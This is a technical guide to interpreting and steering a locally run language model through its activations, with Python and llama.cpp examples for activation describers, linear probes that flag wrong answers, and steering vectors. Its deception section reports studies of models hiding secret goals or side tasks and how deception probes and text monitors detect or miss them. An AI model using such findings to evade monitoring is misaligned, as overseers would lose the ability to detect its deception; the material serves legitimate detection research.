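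LatentQA trains a describer model to put activations into words. Each training example combines an activation, a question about it and the right answer. To make these examples, LatentQA gives the target model an instruction, such as to show a brief sense of triumphant hubris, and records the activations. The describer then has to answer questions about the target model's style from those activations alone. If the examples have too little variety, the describer can memorise superficial links between activations and answers.

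In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wider mix of tasks, including classification and predicting the text around a recorded token. Each added type of data improved the results. In the paper's main example, a model is fine-tuned to make the user guess a secret word, "tree", without ever writing it. The oracle reads that model's activations and answers questions about both the goal and the word. This is a good test because the secret is in the model's weights, not in the prompt. The model's hints may still give the word away, so the oracle should be compared with a reader who sees only the text.

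Natural-language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, don't need question-and-answer data. One model writes a description $d$ of the activation $h$, a second model rebuilds the activation from the text alone, and training reduces the error:

$$\lVert h - R(d) \rVert^2, \qquad d = V(h)$$

A description that misses important information leads to a poor reconstruction, so the reconstruction error measures how much each description captured. A low error doesn't guarantee that every sentence is true, because an invented detail can have little effect on the reconstruction. A user can delete one sentence at a time and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. If it doesn't, the low error isn't evidence for that sentence.

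Neuronpedia hosts several of these autoencoders and also has one that a contributor, Andy Xu, trained for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Xu's autoencoder worked for simple concepts, but Neuronpedia could not reproduce more complex results with it, such as finding a rhyme the model had planned. A notebook by anicka, in *Jacobian lens for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct*, runs the logit lens, the J-lens and a natural-language autoencoder on the same activation, so you can quickly see how far they agree.

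In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) built a describer whose only purpose is to list all the instructions a model has received. It reads Qwen3.5-9B's layer 16 activations at the last 128 tokens of an answer. The describer reuses the target model's weights and adds an adapter and a small network that turns each activation into an input vector. A machine that can run the target can therefore nearly always run the describer too. The researchers trained it first on example lists, then with a judge model that rewarded recovered instructions and penalised invented ones.

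They tested it on 1,000 prompts, half of which contained a covert goal or an instruction planted in a document. For comparison, they retrained LatentQA and an activation oracle on the same Qwen model. They also gave GPT-5.5 the text of the answer without any activations.

| Describer | Instructions recovered | Planted or covert instructions recovered | Invented items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, text of the answer only | 59.0% | 54.6% | 0.0% |
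| LatentQA | 44.2% | 35.6% | 2.1% |
| Activation oracle | 53.6% | 44.8% | 0.6% |
| PRISM | 76.7% | 76.0% | 2.0% |

Two of the describers that read activations did worse than GPT-5.5, a strong model that read only the answer. This isn't visible in the paper's main score, which puts the activation oracle ahead of GPT-5.5, at 0.532 to 0.361, because that score includes a penalty for long lists. The penalty lowered GPT-5.5's score by 0.229. GPT-5.5 is also a much larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the activations contribute. PRISM clearly beat GPT-5.5, but unlike GPT-5.5, it had been trained on lists of this kind. A fairer comparison would have used a model of PRISM's size, trained the same way on the answer's text.

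The low rates of invented items also need some caution. The simpler describers often wrote a one-line summary, which leaves little room for error. The judge also accepted any item supported by the prompt or the answer, so a plausible inference from the text counted as correct. Fabrications still occurred. For example, the baselines added a sports-betting goal that appeared nowhere in a harmless role-play prompt.

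PRISM also recovers instructions that the model refused to follow. In one benchmark, the target model complied with none of 1,500 harmful prompts, but PRISM recovered 61.5% of the harmful instructions. Its list therefore describes what the model has read, which someone who runs a model at home can usually check in her own log. The list would be more useful when the prompt contains long web pages or documents that she hasn't read.

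### Does the description come from the activation?

An activation holds a lot of information about the preceding text, so a describer can roughly reconstruct that text and then guess the rest as any reader would. Suppose the user gives an oracle the vector from the end of the composer question and asks whether the model knows the answer. The oracle might detect an obscure name and reply that the model is unsure, because models often are about obscure people. It would be right fairly often without having found any sign of uncertainty in the vector. Barez and colleagues cite recent studies that found such shortcuts severe and common in existing describers.

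Gressel and colleagues tested where PRISM's information came from. They kept each answer fixed and recomputed its activations while blocking attention to the prompt, so the vectors could reflect the prompt only through the words of the answer. PRISM still recovered 53.8% of the instructions, about seven-tenths of its normal result. It recovered 44.3% when a neutral placeholder replaced the user's prompt. Both conditions were unlike anything in PRISM's training, which could have lowered the scores, so they don't treat the scores as an exact measure of how much came from the answer and how much from the prompt. But the results suggest that many of the instructions could be recovered from the answer itself.

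A stricter test changes the activation and leaves the text alone. Tang and colleagues trained small models to report the value of one of their own neurons. On ordinary text, the reports tracked the true values closely. But when the researchers replaced the value during the run, the reports were no better than chance for neurons in late layers at positions away from the end of the text. The models had learned to predict the value from other signals that usually accompany it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. Training on both replaced and natural values fixed most of the problem. These models were reporting on themselves and had the text as input, but the same test works for a separate describer.

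To run this test at home, the user needs a vector with a known meaning. Gurnee and colleagues make one by recording the activation after "Tell me about lightning" and subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. The user adds this vector to the activation for the composer question and asks the oracle to describe the result. If the description doesn't mention lightning, the oracle has missed something that is certainly there. An oracle might also mention storms whenever its input is unusual, so it's worth repeating the test with a random vector of the same length, as Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*.

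Passing that test shows only that the oracle can read a strong, artificial signal. To find out whether it can detect guessing, she needs labelled answers and a text-only comparison. Suppose the model answers 200 questions and gets 60 wrong. From the activations, the oracle flags 45 of the wrong answers and 35 of the right ones. An ordinary model that sees only the questions flags 42 of the wrong answers and 37 of the right ones. The oracle's result would look useful without this comparison, but a difference of three wrong answers could easily be chance.

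In a comment on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a reader compared two ways to detect when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was silently following a hint. One was a ready-made J-lens for the model, and the other was a simple classifier based on word counts in the transcript. The lens scored 0.746 on new examples and the classifier scored 0.690. The lens's lead was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

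## Building an alarm from activations

A program needs only one number and a threshold to warn the user that an answer is probably wrong. A linear probe computes that number with about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the model itself uses about 16 billion, so the alarm can run during generation with almost no extra computation. Most of the effort goes into preparing the labelled examples and finding out what the probe has learned from them.

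### Defining the event and labelling examples

Nobody can tell from a single answer whether the model was guessing, so the user needs to train the probe on a label she can check, such as whether the answer is wrong or whether ten fresh answers to the same question disagree. The disagreement label misses errors that the model repeats every time, but a probe trained on it can estimate semantic entropy without generating the extra answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) describes earlier probes of this kind as competitive with repeated sampling, though somewhat less accurate.

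Suppose she chooses wrong answers as the event to detect. She collects 1,000 questions with known answers, runs them through her own model with her usual settings, and marks each answer right or wrong. If the model again gets 30% wrong, she has 300 examples of the event. Answers such as "I don't know" are neither right nor wrong, so she replaces those questions with others.

A linear probe may need only tens to hundreds of examples, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026). When the event is rare, keeping all the ordinary examples is better than discarding most of them to get two equal groups. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes for spam and dishonesty on one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds of negative examples raised the AUC of the best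 probes by about 0.05. AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Doubling the number of positives with examples written by a language model also helped, but increasing it ten or twenty times made the probes worse, apparently because they learned that model's style.

Long answers are harder to label. Obeso and colleagues had Claude search the web to check every name, date and citation in a model's answers. A person who reviewed 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. In a second test, Claude found 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Labeling errors at this rate limit how good a probe can get and how precisely anyone can measure its performance.

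### Fitting the probe

The user records the vector at the last prompt token for each question, at several layers. For a vector $h$, the probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where training chooses the 4,096 weights in $w$ and the offset $b$. With 600 training examples and 4,096 weights, a linear rule can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the training examples therefore means nothing. She needs one set of questions for training, another for choosing the threshold and a third for testing:

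```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
from sklearn.metrics import roc_auc_score
from sklearn.pipeline import make_pipeline
from sklearn.preprocessing import StandardScaler

X = np.load("layer16.npy")   # 1,000 rows of 4,096 numbers
y = np.load("wrong.npy")     # 1 = wrong answer, 0 = right
part = np.load("part.npy")   # 0 = train, 1 = threshold, 2 = test

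probe = make_pipeline(StandardScaler(),
                      LogisticRegression(C=0.01, max_iter=2000))
probe.fit(X[part == 0], y[part == 0])
s = probe.decision_function(X)          # w·h + b

threshold = np.quantile(s[(part == 1) & (y == 0)], 0.90)
test = part == 2
print("AUC", roc_auc_score(y[test], s[test]))
print("caught", (s[test & (y == 1)] > threshold).mean())
print("false alarms", (s[test & (y == 0)] > threshold).mean())
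```

The scaler gives every position in the vector the same spread, and a small `C` keeps the weights small. Each topic should go entirely into either the training set or the test set. If questions about composers are in both, the probe can score well by learning which composers the model gets wrong.

She should choose the layer using only the training questions. Published choices vary a lot. Obeso and colleagues read the vector 95% of the way through the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports the best results for Llama-3.1-8B between layers 12 and 23 of 32.

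An even simpler probe uses the difference between the two groups' average vectors as $w$. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared ways of finding such directions on 15 tasks and ten models. Averages of activations gave the best detectors. Directions computed from gradients (how the model's error changes with small changes to its activations or weights) worked better for changing the model's behaviour, so a direction that works well as an alarm isn't necessarily a good steering vector.

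### Pooling, thresholds and actions

A probe on the last prompt token gives one score per question, but a probe on the answer gives one score per token, and the program has to combine them. Suppose four tokens score −3, −2, 4 and −3. The mean is −1 and the maximum is 4, so with a threshold of 0 only the maximum raises an alarm. The maximum suits an event that occurs at one word, such as a false name. For a property of the whole conversation, the mean and weighted averages worked better in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), and the last token alone gave consistently poor results.

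The script sets the threshold so that 10% of the right answers in the second part exceed it. With 140 right answers there, only 14 exceed it, so the actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. For a rate of 1%, she would need around 1,000 right answers to have even ten above the threshold.

The threshold also has to apply to the pooled score. If a single token has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the tokens were independent, an answer of 200 tokens would have a chance of

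$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

When the alarm goes off, the program can display a warning, stop the answer or run a slower check. The user already has a slower check, in which she generates nine more answers to see whether the city changes. With the probe as a filter, she needs to generate the extra answers only for flagged questions.

### How many alarms are right

The share of alarms that are right depends on how common the event is. If a share $\pi$ of prompts are true cases, the probe detects a share $d$ of them, and a share $f$ of the other prompts set off false alarms, then

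$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f}$$

If a probe detects 95% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of other prompts, then in 10,000 prompts with 10 true cases it will catch 9.5 of them on average and raise about 100 false alarms. About 1 alarm in 12 will be correct. A second check that confirms 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones would leave about 8.6 true and 5 false, provided its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's.

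Wrong answers are much more common than that. On trivia questions, a linear probe by Obeso and colleagues caught 76% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers while falsely flagging 10% of its right ones. If the user's model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, a probe like this would flag about 230 wrong answers and 70 right ones, so 77% of the flagged answers would be wrong. If the model got only 50 questions wrong, that share would fall to 29%.

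The AUC hides this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including ones with far too many false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for detecting false statements by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the cases at a 2% false alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. It is more useful to compare probes by their detection rate at an acceptable false alarm rate.

### Invented facts

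Obeso and colleagues tested the case closest to the user's, on the same Llama model. Their training set had about 25,000 answers from five models. They compared two kinds of probe with entropy, the perplexity of the model's own answer and semantic entropy. The table gives the AUC for Llama-3.1-8B, with the best of the three uncertainty measures in each row:

| Test set | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA adapter |
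|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.760 (perplexity) | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| Long medical answers | 0.665 (entropy) | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.938 (entropy) | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| Mathematics | 0.852 (semantic entropy) | 0.845 | 0.885 |

On short trivia answers, token entropy beat the linear probe, and at a 10% false alarm rate it caught 86% of wrong answers, against 76% for the probe. A user who mostly asks for single facts should therefore start with entropy, which she can compute from the token probabilities her engine already provides. The linear probe is clearly better on long answers, where many tokens are uncertain only because the wording could vary. Probes trained only on short answers lost about 0.10 AUC on long ones, so the training examples should resemble the answers she wants to monitor.

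The adapter improves detection but changes the model. Obeso and colleagues kept the model's behaviour almost the same by penalising changes to its output during training, and detection reached an AUC of 0.890 on the long factual answers.

None of the three uncertainty measures was trained on labels, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of activations from the value of labelled data. The AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower when a different model had written the answer, which suggests that much of the signal is in the text. In those cases, the probe had only the activations of a second model processing the finished text, so it can't have been detecting the internal uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

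Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop answers. On a set of hard factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Replacing flagged answers with "I don't know" raised the accuracy of the rest, but reducing invented facts by a meaningful amount also removed about half of the correct answers. They consider this impractical for real use. At home, you can display a warning next to a flagged answer instead, so no correct answers are lost.

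### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues built a probe to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training examples. The probe read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and averaged an AUC above 0.91 on six other datasets. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best text monitor, a prompted language model, caught 55%.

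The text monitors used up to a million times as much computation as the probe. That is a strong reason to use the probe as a first filter, but it doesn't show how well a text classifier that used as little computation would perform. McKenzie and colleagues also sent the conversations with middling probe scores to a language model and averaged the two scores. This combination outperformed either method alone, except when the language model was the strongest one tested.

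The researchers used a word-count classifier to remove training examples whose label depended on a few words, but the probe still relied on some shortcuts. For example, it flagged a question about leaving through emergency exit doors with a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when they deleted "emergency". Retraining with as few as 32 examples from the target setting improved the probe noticeably.

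### Deception

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built the standard deception probe. They instructed a model to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, then made it produce the same factual statement under each instruction. They trained the probe to identify the instruction from the model's activations over the statement. Because the statements are identical, a classifier given only the words would have an AUC of 0.5. The probe reached AUCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading, but it sometimes fired on completely honest replies. In those tests, honest and deceptive replies use different words, so the probe's AUCs need to be compared with those of a text-only classifier.

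Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B and ten deception datasets. The average AUC was 0.689. On one dataset the AUC was 0.374, so honest answers usually scored higher than deceptive ones. They trained 2,000 variants to find out why. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer only 2.7%. The best single wording raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but they could only do that after seeing the results.

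One explanation is that such a probe detects the instruction to deceive. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that some of these probes respond to a deceptive prompt whether or not the model then deceives. Probes trained only on neutrally worded pairs also failed after trivial changes of style. Adding four writing styles to the training data fixed this, even for styles that weren't included.

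*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results so far. Its dataset has 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, labelled for statements that the model had reason to believe were false, and 152,980 of them form the full training set. After an answer, the program adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", uses the probe to score the replies "Yes." and "No." separately, and subtracts one score from the other. This removes any bias that comes from the conversation itself.

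In one test of agents with a secret side task, the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. At a 1% false alarm rate, one probe's detection rate was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor built on Kimi K3, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same data they used for testing, so a new deployment could have more false alarms. The probes were far weaker on the smallest models, the ones most people run at home.

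In another test, two fine-tuned models each denied having a particular hidden goal, in the same words. The denial was true for one and false for the other, and a probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995. A text classifier can't do this because the text is identical. But the models had different weights, so part of the difference the probe detected could come from the fine-tuning itself.

Token probabilities are a low-compute alternative to probes here too. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying replies to the added question, without reading any activations. Across eight models with hidden goals, this method had a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The probes clearly outperformed it in the test with agents.

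### A text classifier at equal cost

The fairest baseline for a linear probe is a linear classifier on word or character counts, trained on the same labels. It takes about as little compute, and it shows how well surface wording alone predicts the labels. Tsatsos made this comparison for harmful requests on four base models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The 450 training prompts include alarming words in both classes. For example, one harmless prompt is a question about killing a Python process, and one harmful prompt is a question about killing a person.

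| Test prompts | Probes on four models | Best text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| held-out types from the training set | 0.878 to 0.931 | 0.728 |
| prompts from other sources | 0.669 to 0.840 | 0.640 |

In the first test, the probes clearly picked up something beyond the words. Most of that lead disappeared on the new prompts, and for Llama-3.1-8B only 0.03 remained. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that only sounded dangerous. Tsatsos cites an earlier study by Wang and colleagues in which word counts did as well as probes and both failed on new data.

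The user can run the same comparison by replacing the activations with her questions, stored as an array of strings:

```python
from sklearn.feature_extraction.text import TfidfVectorizer

reader = make_pipeline(
    TfidfVectorizer(analyzer="char_wb", ngram_range=(3, 5),
                    sublinear_tf=True),
    LogisticRegression(max_iter=2000))
reader.fit(questions[part == 0], y[part == 0])
```

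This classifier counts sequences of three to five characters, which worked best in Tsatsos's tests. Suppose it gets an AUC of 0.80 on her test questions and the probe gets 0.82. With 60 wrong and 140 right answers, each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so she has no evidence that the activations helped.

A larger lead could still come from topic, if the probe is better than character counts at detecting subjects the model often gets wrong. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) deals with this by comparing each case only with others from the same scenario, so a score based on the scenario alone gets exactly 0.5. The user could likewise rank composers only against others of similar fame. The strictest version compares right and wrong answers to the same question. Only a probe that reads the answer can pass this test, because the vector at the last prompt token is the same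 whichever answer follows.

She should also fit the probe once with shuffled labels. Its AUC on the test questions should be close to 0.5. If several random shuffles score well above that, information is leaking between the parts, for instance through duplicate questions.

### New data and new versions of the model

On new kinds of prompts, the threshold usually fails before the ranking does. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts from the same source as the training set. It caught between 19% and 34% of unsafe prompts from other sources, because their scores were lower overall. A user who builds her alarm from trivia questions therefore needs to reset the threshold using questions she really asks.

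Probes still worked after the model was updated. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to the instruction-tuned version and to a reasoning model derived from the same base. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the original type of prompt. A rotation of 30° should leave about 87% of the separation between the groups, since cos 30° is 0.87, and the probes on the reasoning models kept somewhat more than expected from the angle. A probe doesn't carry over to an unrelated model, whose vectors use different directions.

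Quantisation can move the threshold, as Varshney's constructed example showed, and can also change the behaviour that the labels describe. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026), rounding a model to 8 bits changed nothing, while at 4 bits the model stayed fluent but a preference it had learned in training shifted. Labels made for the original file may then be wrong for the quantised one. After any change of model, file or chat template, the user should generate and label fresh answers to a few hundred of her questions, then recompute the AUC and the threshold. If the AUC has dropped, she refits the probe.

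### Ready-made probes and where they plug in

Hollinsworth and colleagues have released their trained probes for models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3 families. The probes are meant to detect statements the model believes to be false, so they won't catch the wrong answer "Leipzig" if the model believes it is the right city. The larger probes read six layers over the whole last exchange, so they are easiest to run in Python after the answer is complete.

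For other purposes, downloading data is more useful than downloading a probe. Obeso and colleagues have released their labelled answers, and found that a Mistral model learned about as well from a Llama model's answers as from its own. The user could run those answers through her model, record the activations and train a probe for her exact model file. McKenzie and colleagues have also published their training data and code.

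A linear probe is just 4,097 numbers. The scaling step can go into them too, so that the engine has to do only one multiplication and addition per position:

$$w'_j = \frac{w_j}{s_j}, \qquad b' = b - \sum_j \frac{w_j m_j}{s_j}$$

$m_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and spread of position $j$ in the training vectors. The probe then works in any program that provides the same layer's vector at the same token. In llama.cpp, the callback that saves a vector can compute the score instead, and a program with its own generation loop can stop before picking the next token. A PyTorch hook or an MLX wrapper can do the same. A probe with a LoRA adapter also needs an engine that applies the adapter while processing the text.

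vLLM-Lens returns activations only with the finished answer, so it can support a warning but can't stop an answer halfway. Ollama and LM Studio have no place to attach a probe. Their users can replay a finished conversation through llama.cpp and score it there.

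## Building a steering vector and applying it to a running model

To steer the model, the engine adds a direction to the model's activations, whereas a probe only compares them with one. The user still wants shorter answers, so she needs a vector that separates terse text from wordy text. Computing it takes minutes, and the result depends mostly on the examples she chooses.

### Pairs that differ in one trait

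Goedecke, in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, describes a simple recipe. Run the same hundred prompts twice, once as they are and once with the words "respond tersely" added, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The user can get a larger difference by asking for long answers in the second set:

- "Answer in one short sentence. Where did this composer study?"
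- "Answer in several long paragraphs. Where did this composer study?"

Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, so the subtraction mostly cancels its topic. The remainder varies from question to question, so averaging over more pairs shrinks it. Any trait that differs in the same way in every pair stays in the vector. If the wordy instruction also asked for examples, the vector would steer the model away from examples as well as long answers. If the terse instruction were rude, the answers could become rude too.

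You could also replace the two instructions with finished answers to the same question, one short and one long. The activations then come from terse and wordy writing itself, rather than from a request for it. This takes more work because the answers should otherwise have the same content.

### From differences to a vector

For pair $i$, let $d_i$ be the terse activation minus the wordy one, at the same layer. The steering vector is the average over $n$ pairs, and during generation the engine adds it with a strength $a$:

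$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad h' = h + a\,v$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers and there were two pairs, with differences of (2, 0) and (4, −2). Their average is $v$ = (3, −1). For an activation $h$ = (1, 2), two strengths give these results:

| $a$ | $h'$ | Length of $h'$ | Cosine with $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 1.5) | 2.92 | 0.65 |
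| 2 | (7, 0) | 7.00 | 0.95 |

The next module normalises $h'$ before using it, so its direction matters more than its length. At $a = 2$, $h'$ points almost entirely along $v$. In a real model, the text starts to repeat itself or lose the topic at this point. A negative $a$ pushes the other way, so at $a = -0.5$, $h'$ is (−0.5, 2.5), which should make answers longer.

A strength that works well for one model can be far too high for another, because their activations have different lengths. The ratio $a\lVert v\rVert / \lVert h\rVert$ is easier to compare across models. In the table, it is 0.71 for the weaker setting and 2.83 for the stronger one. Starting with a ratio well below 1 and increasing the strength in small steps is safer than copying a number from a guide.

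### A version in Python

With the model and tokeniser already loaded in Transformers, and `questions` holding her 100 questions, this script builds the vector for one layer:

```python
def record(style, question):
    ids = tok.apply_chat_template(
        [{"role": "user", "content": f"{style} {question}"}],
        add_generation_prompt=True, return_dict=True,
        return_tensors="pt").to(model.device)
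    with torch.no_grad():
        out = model(**ids, output_hidden_states=True)
    return out.hidden_states[16][0, -1].float().cpu()

terse = "Answer in one short sentence."
wordy = "Answer in several long paragraphs."
v = torch.stack([record(terse, q) - record(wordy, q)
                 for q in questions]).mean(dim=0)
```

It reads the last prompt token. A forward hook that returns a value then does the steering:

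```python
a = 0.5

def steer(module, args, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    h = h + a * v.to(h.device, h.dtype)
    return (h,) + output[1:] if isinstance(output, tuple) else h

handle = model.model.layers[15].register_forward_hook(steer)
out = model.generate(**inputs, max_new_tokens=200)
handle.remove()
```

Here `inputs` holds an ordinary question with no instruction about length. The user can change `a` between answers without reloading anything. If she changes it mid-conversation, the KV cache still contains keys and values computed at the old strength, so comparing strengths requires a fresh conversation for each one.

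The hook steers the prompt tokens as well as the answer. To avoid steering the prompt, she could apply the vector only when `h.shape[1]` is 1, as it is during decoding. The first token of the answer would then be unsteered, because the model predicts it from the last prompt token.

On a Mac, the MLX wrapper that recorded activations can also steer the model if it returns `out + a * v` instead of `out`.

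### Choosing the layers

As with a probe, the user has to find a good layer by trying several. In a 32-layer model, she could record activations from all the layers in one pass, then steer at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, testing each with 30 questions. She would look for the layer where steering shortens the answers most before the text gets worse.

Many tools add a separate vector at each of a range of layers. Each addition stays in the residual stream, so the effects accumulate. If 20 vectors all pointed the same way, a strength of 0.8 would add a total of 16 times the length of one vector. The real total is smaller because the directions differ and the layers in between react to the change. Even so, a strength that works over 20 layers is usually too weak for one, and using a single-layer strength at all 20 can wreck the output.

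She should also check that 100 pairs are enough. As in Varshney's comparison of directions, she can build one vector from the first 50 pairs and another from the rest. A cosine similarity close to 1 between the two means more pairs would hardly change the direction.

### The first principal component

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a common alternative to the average. Its first component is the direction along which the differences are largest, measured by their squares:

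$$u = \underset{\lVert u \rVert = 1}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} (u \cdot d_i)^2$$

For (2, 0) and (4, −2), it is (0.92, −0.38), about 4 degrees from the average. Large differences count for more in the sum of squares, which helps if they come from the pairs that show the trait most clearly but hurts if they are large for some other reason.

The sign of the component is ambiguous. Because of the squares, (−0.92, 0.38) gives the same sum, and a program may return either vector. One makes answers shorter and the other makes them longer. The usual fix is to compute $u \cdot v$ with the average difference $v$ and reverse $u$ if the result is negative. If there is one vector per layer, each one needs this check. If the signs are right at layers 10 to 18 and wrong at 19 to 27, the two groups push answers in opposite directions, and changing the sign of the overall strength doesn't help because it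 reverses both.

Some PCA routines, including the one in the Python library scikit-learn, subtract the average from the data first. With paired differences, that average is the direction the user wants. In the example, the centred differences are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so the component becomes (0.71, −0.71), which is 27 degrees away from the average and describes how the pairs differ from one another. The plain average avoids both problems, so it is the better first choice.

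### Removing a direction

Instead of adding a vector, the engine can remove the part of the activation that lies along it. With $\hat{v}$ as the steering vector scaled to length 1, the formula is

$$h' = h - s\,(\hat{v} \cdot h)\,\hat{v}$$

At $s = 1$, the activation (1, 2) from the example becomes (0.7, 2.1), which is at a right angle to (3, −1). At $s = 2$ the component along (3, −1) changes sign, and at $s = -1$ it doubles.

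This edit depends on the activation's existing component along $\hat{v}$. If that component is zero, the edit does nothing at any strength. If it is negative, $s = -1$ makes it more negative, so a setting meant to amplify terseness would push that token towards wordiness. By contrast, adding $a\,v$ pushes every token in the same direction by the same amount. The edit is well suited to removing a trait, because $s = 1$ is a natural setting that needs little tuning.

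### Building a vector in llama.cpp

llama.cpp includes a program that builds what it calls a control vector directly from a GGUF file, so the vector comes from the same quantised model that the user chats with. It reads two text files with one prompt per line. Line 1 of the positive file forms a pair with line 1 of the negative file, and the program stops if the files have different numbers of prompts. A prompt that contains line breaks needs each one written as `\n`.

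The program doesn't apply the chat template. The sample prompts in llama.cpp's *cvector-generator* contain the markers of a template that Llama models don't use, so copying them would give the user's model a malformed prompt. She can have her running server write the markers:

```python
import requests

styles = {"terse.txt": "Answer in one short sentence.",
          "wordy.txt": "Answer in several long paragraphs."}

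for name, style in styles.items():
    with open(name, "w") as f:
        for q in questions:
            r = requests.post(
                "http://localhost:8080/apply-template",
                json={"messages": [
                    {"role": "user", "content": f"{style} {q}"}]})
            f.write(r.json()["prompt"].replace("\n", "\\n") + "\n")
```

After stopping the server to free the graphics card, she builds the vector:

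```
llama-cvector-generator -m model.gguf -ngl 99 \
  --positive-file terse.txt --negative-file wordy.txt \
  --method mean -o terse.gguf
```

Without `--method mean`, the program uses PCA. Without `-o`, it writes to `control_vector.gguf`.

The source code, llama.cpp's *cvector-generator.cpp*, shows how it treats each pair:

1. It splits both prompts into tokens and adds spaces to the end of the shorter one until they have the same number.
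2. It runs each prompt through the model and saves the residual stream after every layer except the last, for every token.
3. It subtracts the negative activations from the positive ones, position by position, and drops the positions where nothing differs.
4. After all the pairs, it reduces the collected differences at each layer to one vector, by PCA or by averaging.

The second step differs from the Python script, which used only the last token, and it makes word order important. If the instruction came after the question, most of the remaining differences would come from the instruction's own words, such as "sentence" versus "paragraphs". When the instruction comes first, the activations of the question's tokens differ only because of the instruction before them.

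The two instructions should also have the same number of tokens, which the user can check with `/tokenize`. Otherwise, the program subtracts the activations for different words of the question. These mismatches nearly cancel in the average, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. They don't cancel in PCA, because it squares each difference before adding.

With 100 pairs and 30 differing tokens in each, the differences take about 1.5 GB of main memory for a model of her size, and about twice that while the program rearranges them. Each prompt also has to fit into one physical batch, which is 512 tokens by default. If the engine splits a prompt, the program ignores that prompt's activations and then stops with an error.

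The finished file is only about 0.5 MB and holds 31 vectors for a 32-layer model. It records the architecture, such as `llama`, but not which model it came from. Unrelated models can share an architecture and a vector length, so putting the model's name in the file name helps prevent mix-ups.

If the user builds a second file with PCA, she can compare the two in Python:

```python
import numpy as np
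from gguf import GGUFReader

pca, mean = [{t.name: t.data for t in GGUFReader(f).tensors}
             for f in ("terse-pca.gguf", "terse.gguf")]
for name in mean:
    p, m = pca[name], mean[name]
    size = np.linalg.norm(m)
    print(name, size, p @ m / (np.linalg.norm(p) * size))
```

A negative number in the last column means PCA returned the opposite sign at that layer. The middle column gives the length of the averaged vector, which she needs in order to judge how strong a given scale is.

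### Serving the model with the vector

The server loads the vector when it starts:

```
llama-server -m model.gguf \
  --control-vector-scaled terse.gguf:0.8 \
  --control-vector-layer-range 10 27
```

The scale is the $a$ in the formula, and a negative scale reverses the effect. `--control-vector` without a scale applies the file at full strength. The layer range includes both ends. llama.cpp recommends layers above 10, and its example uses a scale of 0.8 on layers 10 to 31. That example puts a space between the file name and the scale, as older versions required, but by August 2026 Debian listed the form with a colon.

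A user can combine several vectors by separating them with commas, each with its own scale. They all share one layer range.

Finding a good scale takes several attempts, and each one requires restarting the server. In llama.cpp's *Feature Request* (2024), a user proposed endpoints for control vectors like those that already let users rescale LoRA adapters while the server runs. He used control vectors for creative writing, to move between ornate and simple language or between narration and dialogue, and had built a web page with a slider for each vector. Every time he moved a slider, his program had to restart the server and reload the model.

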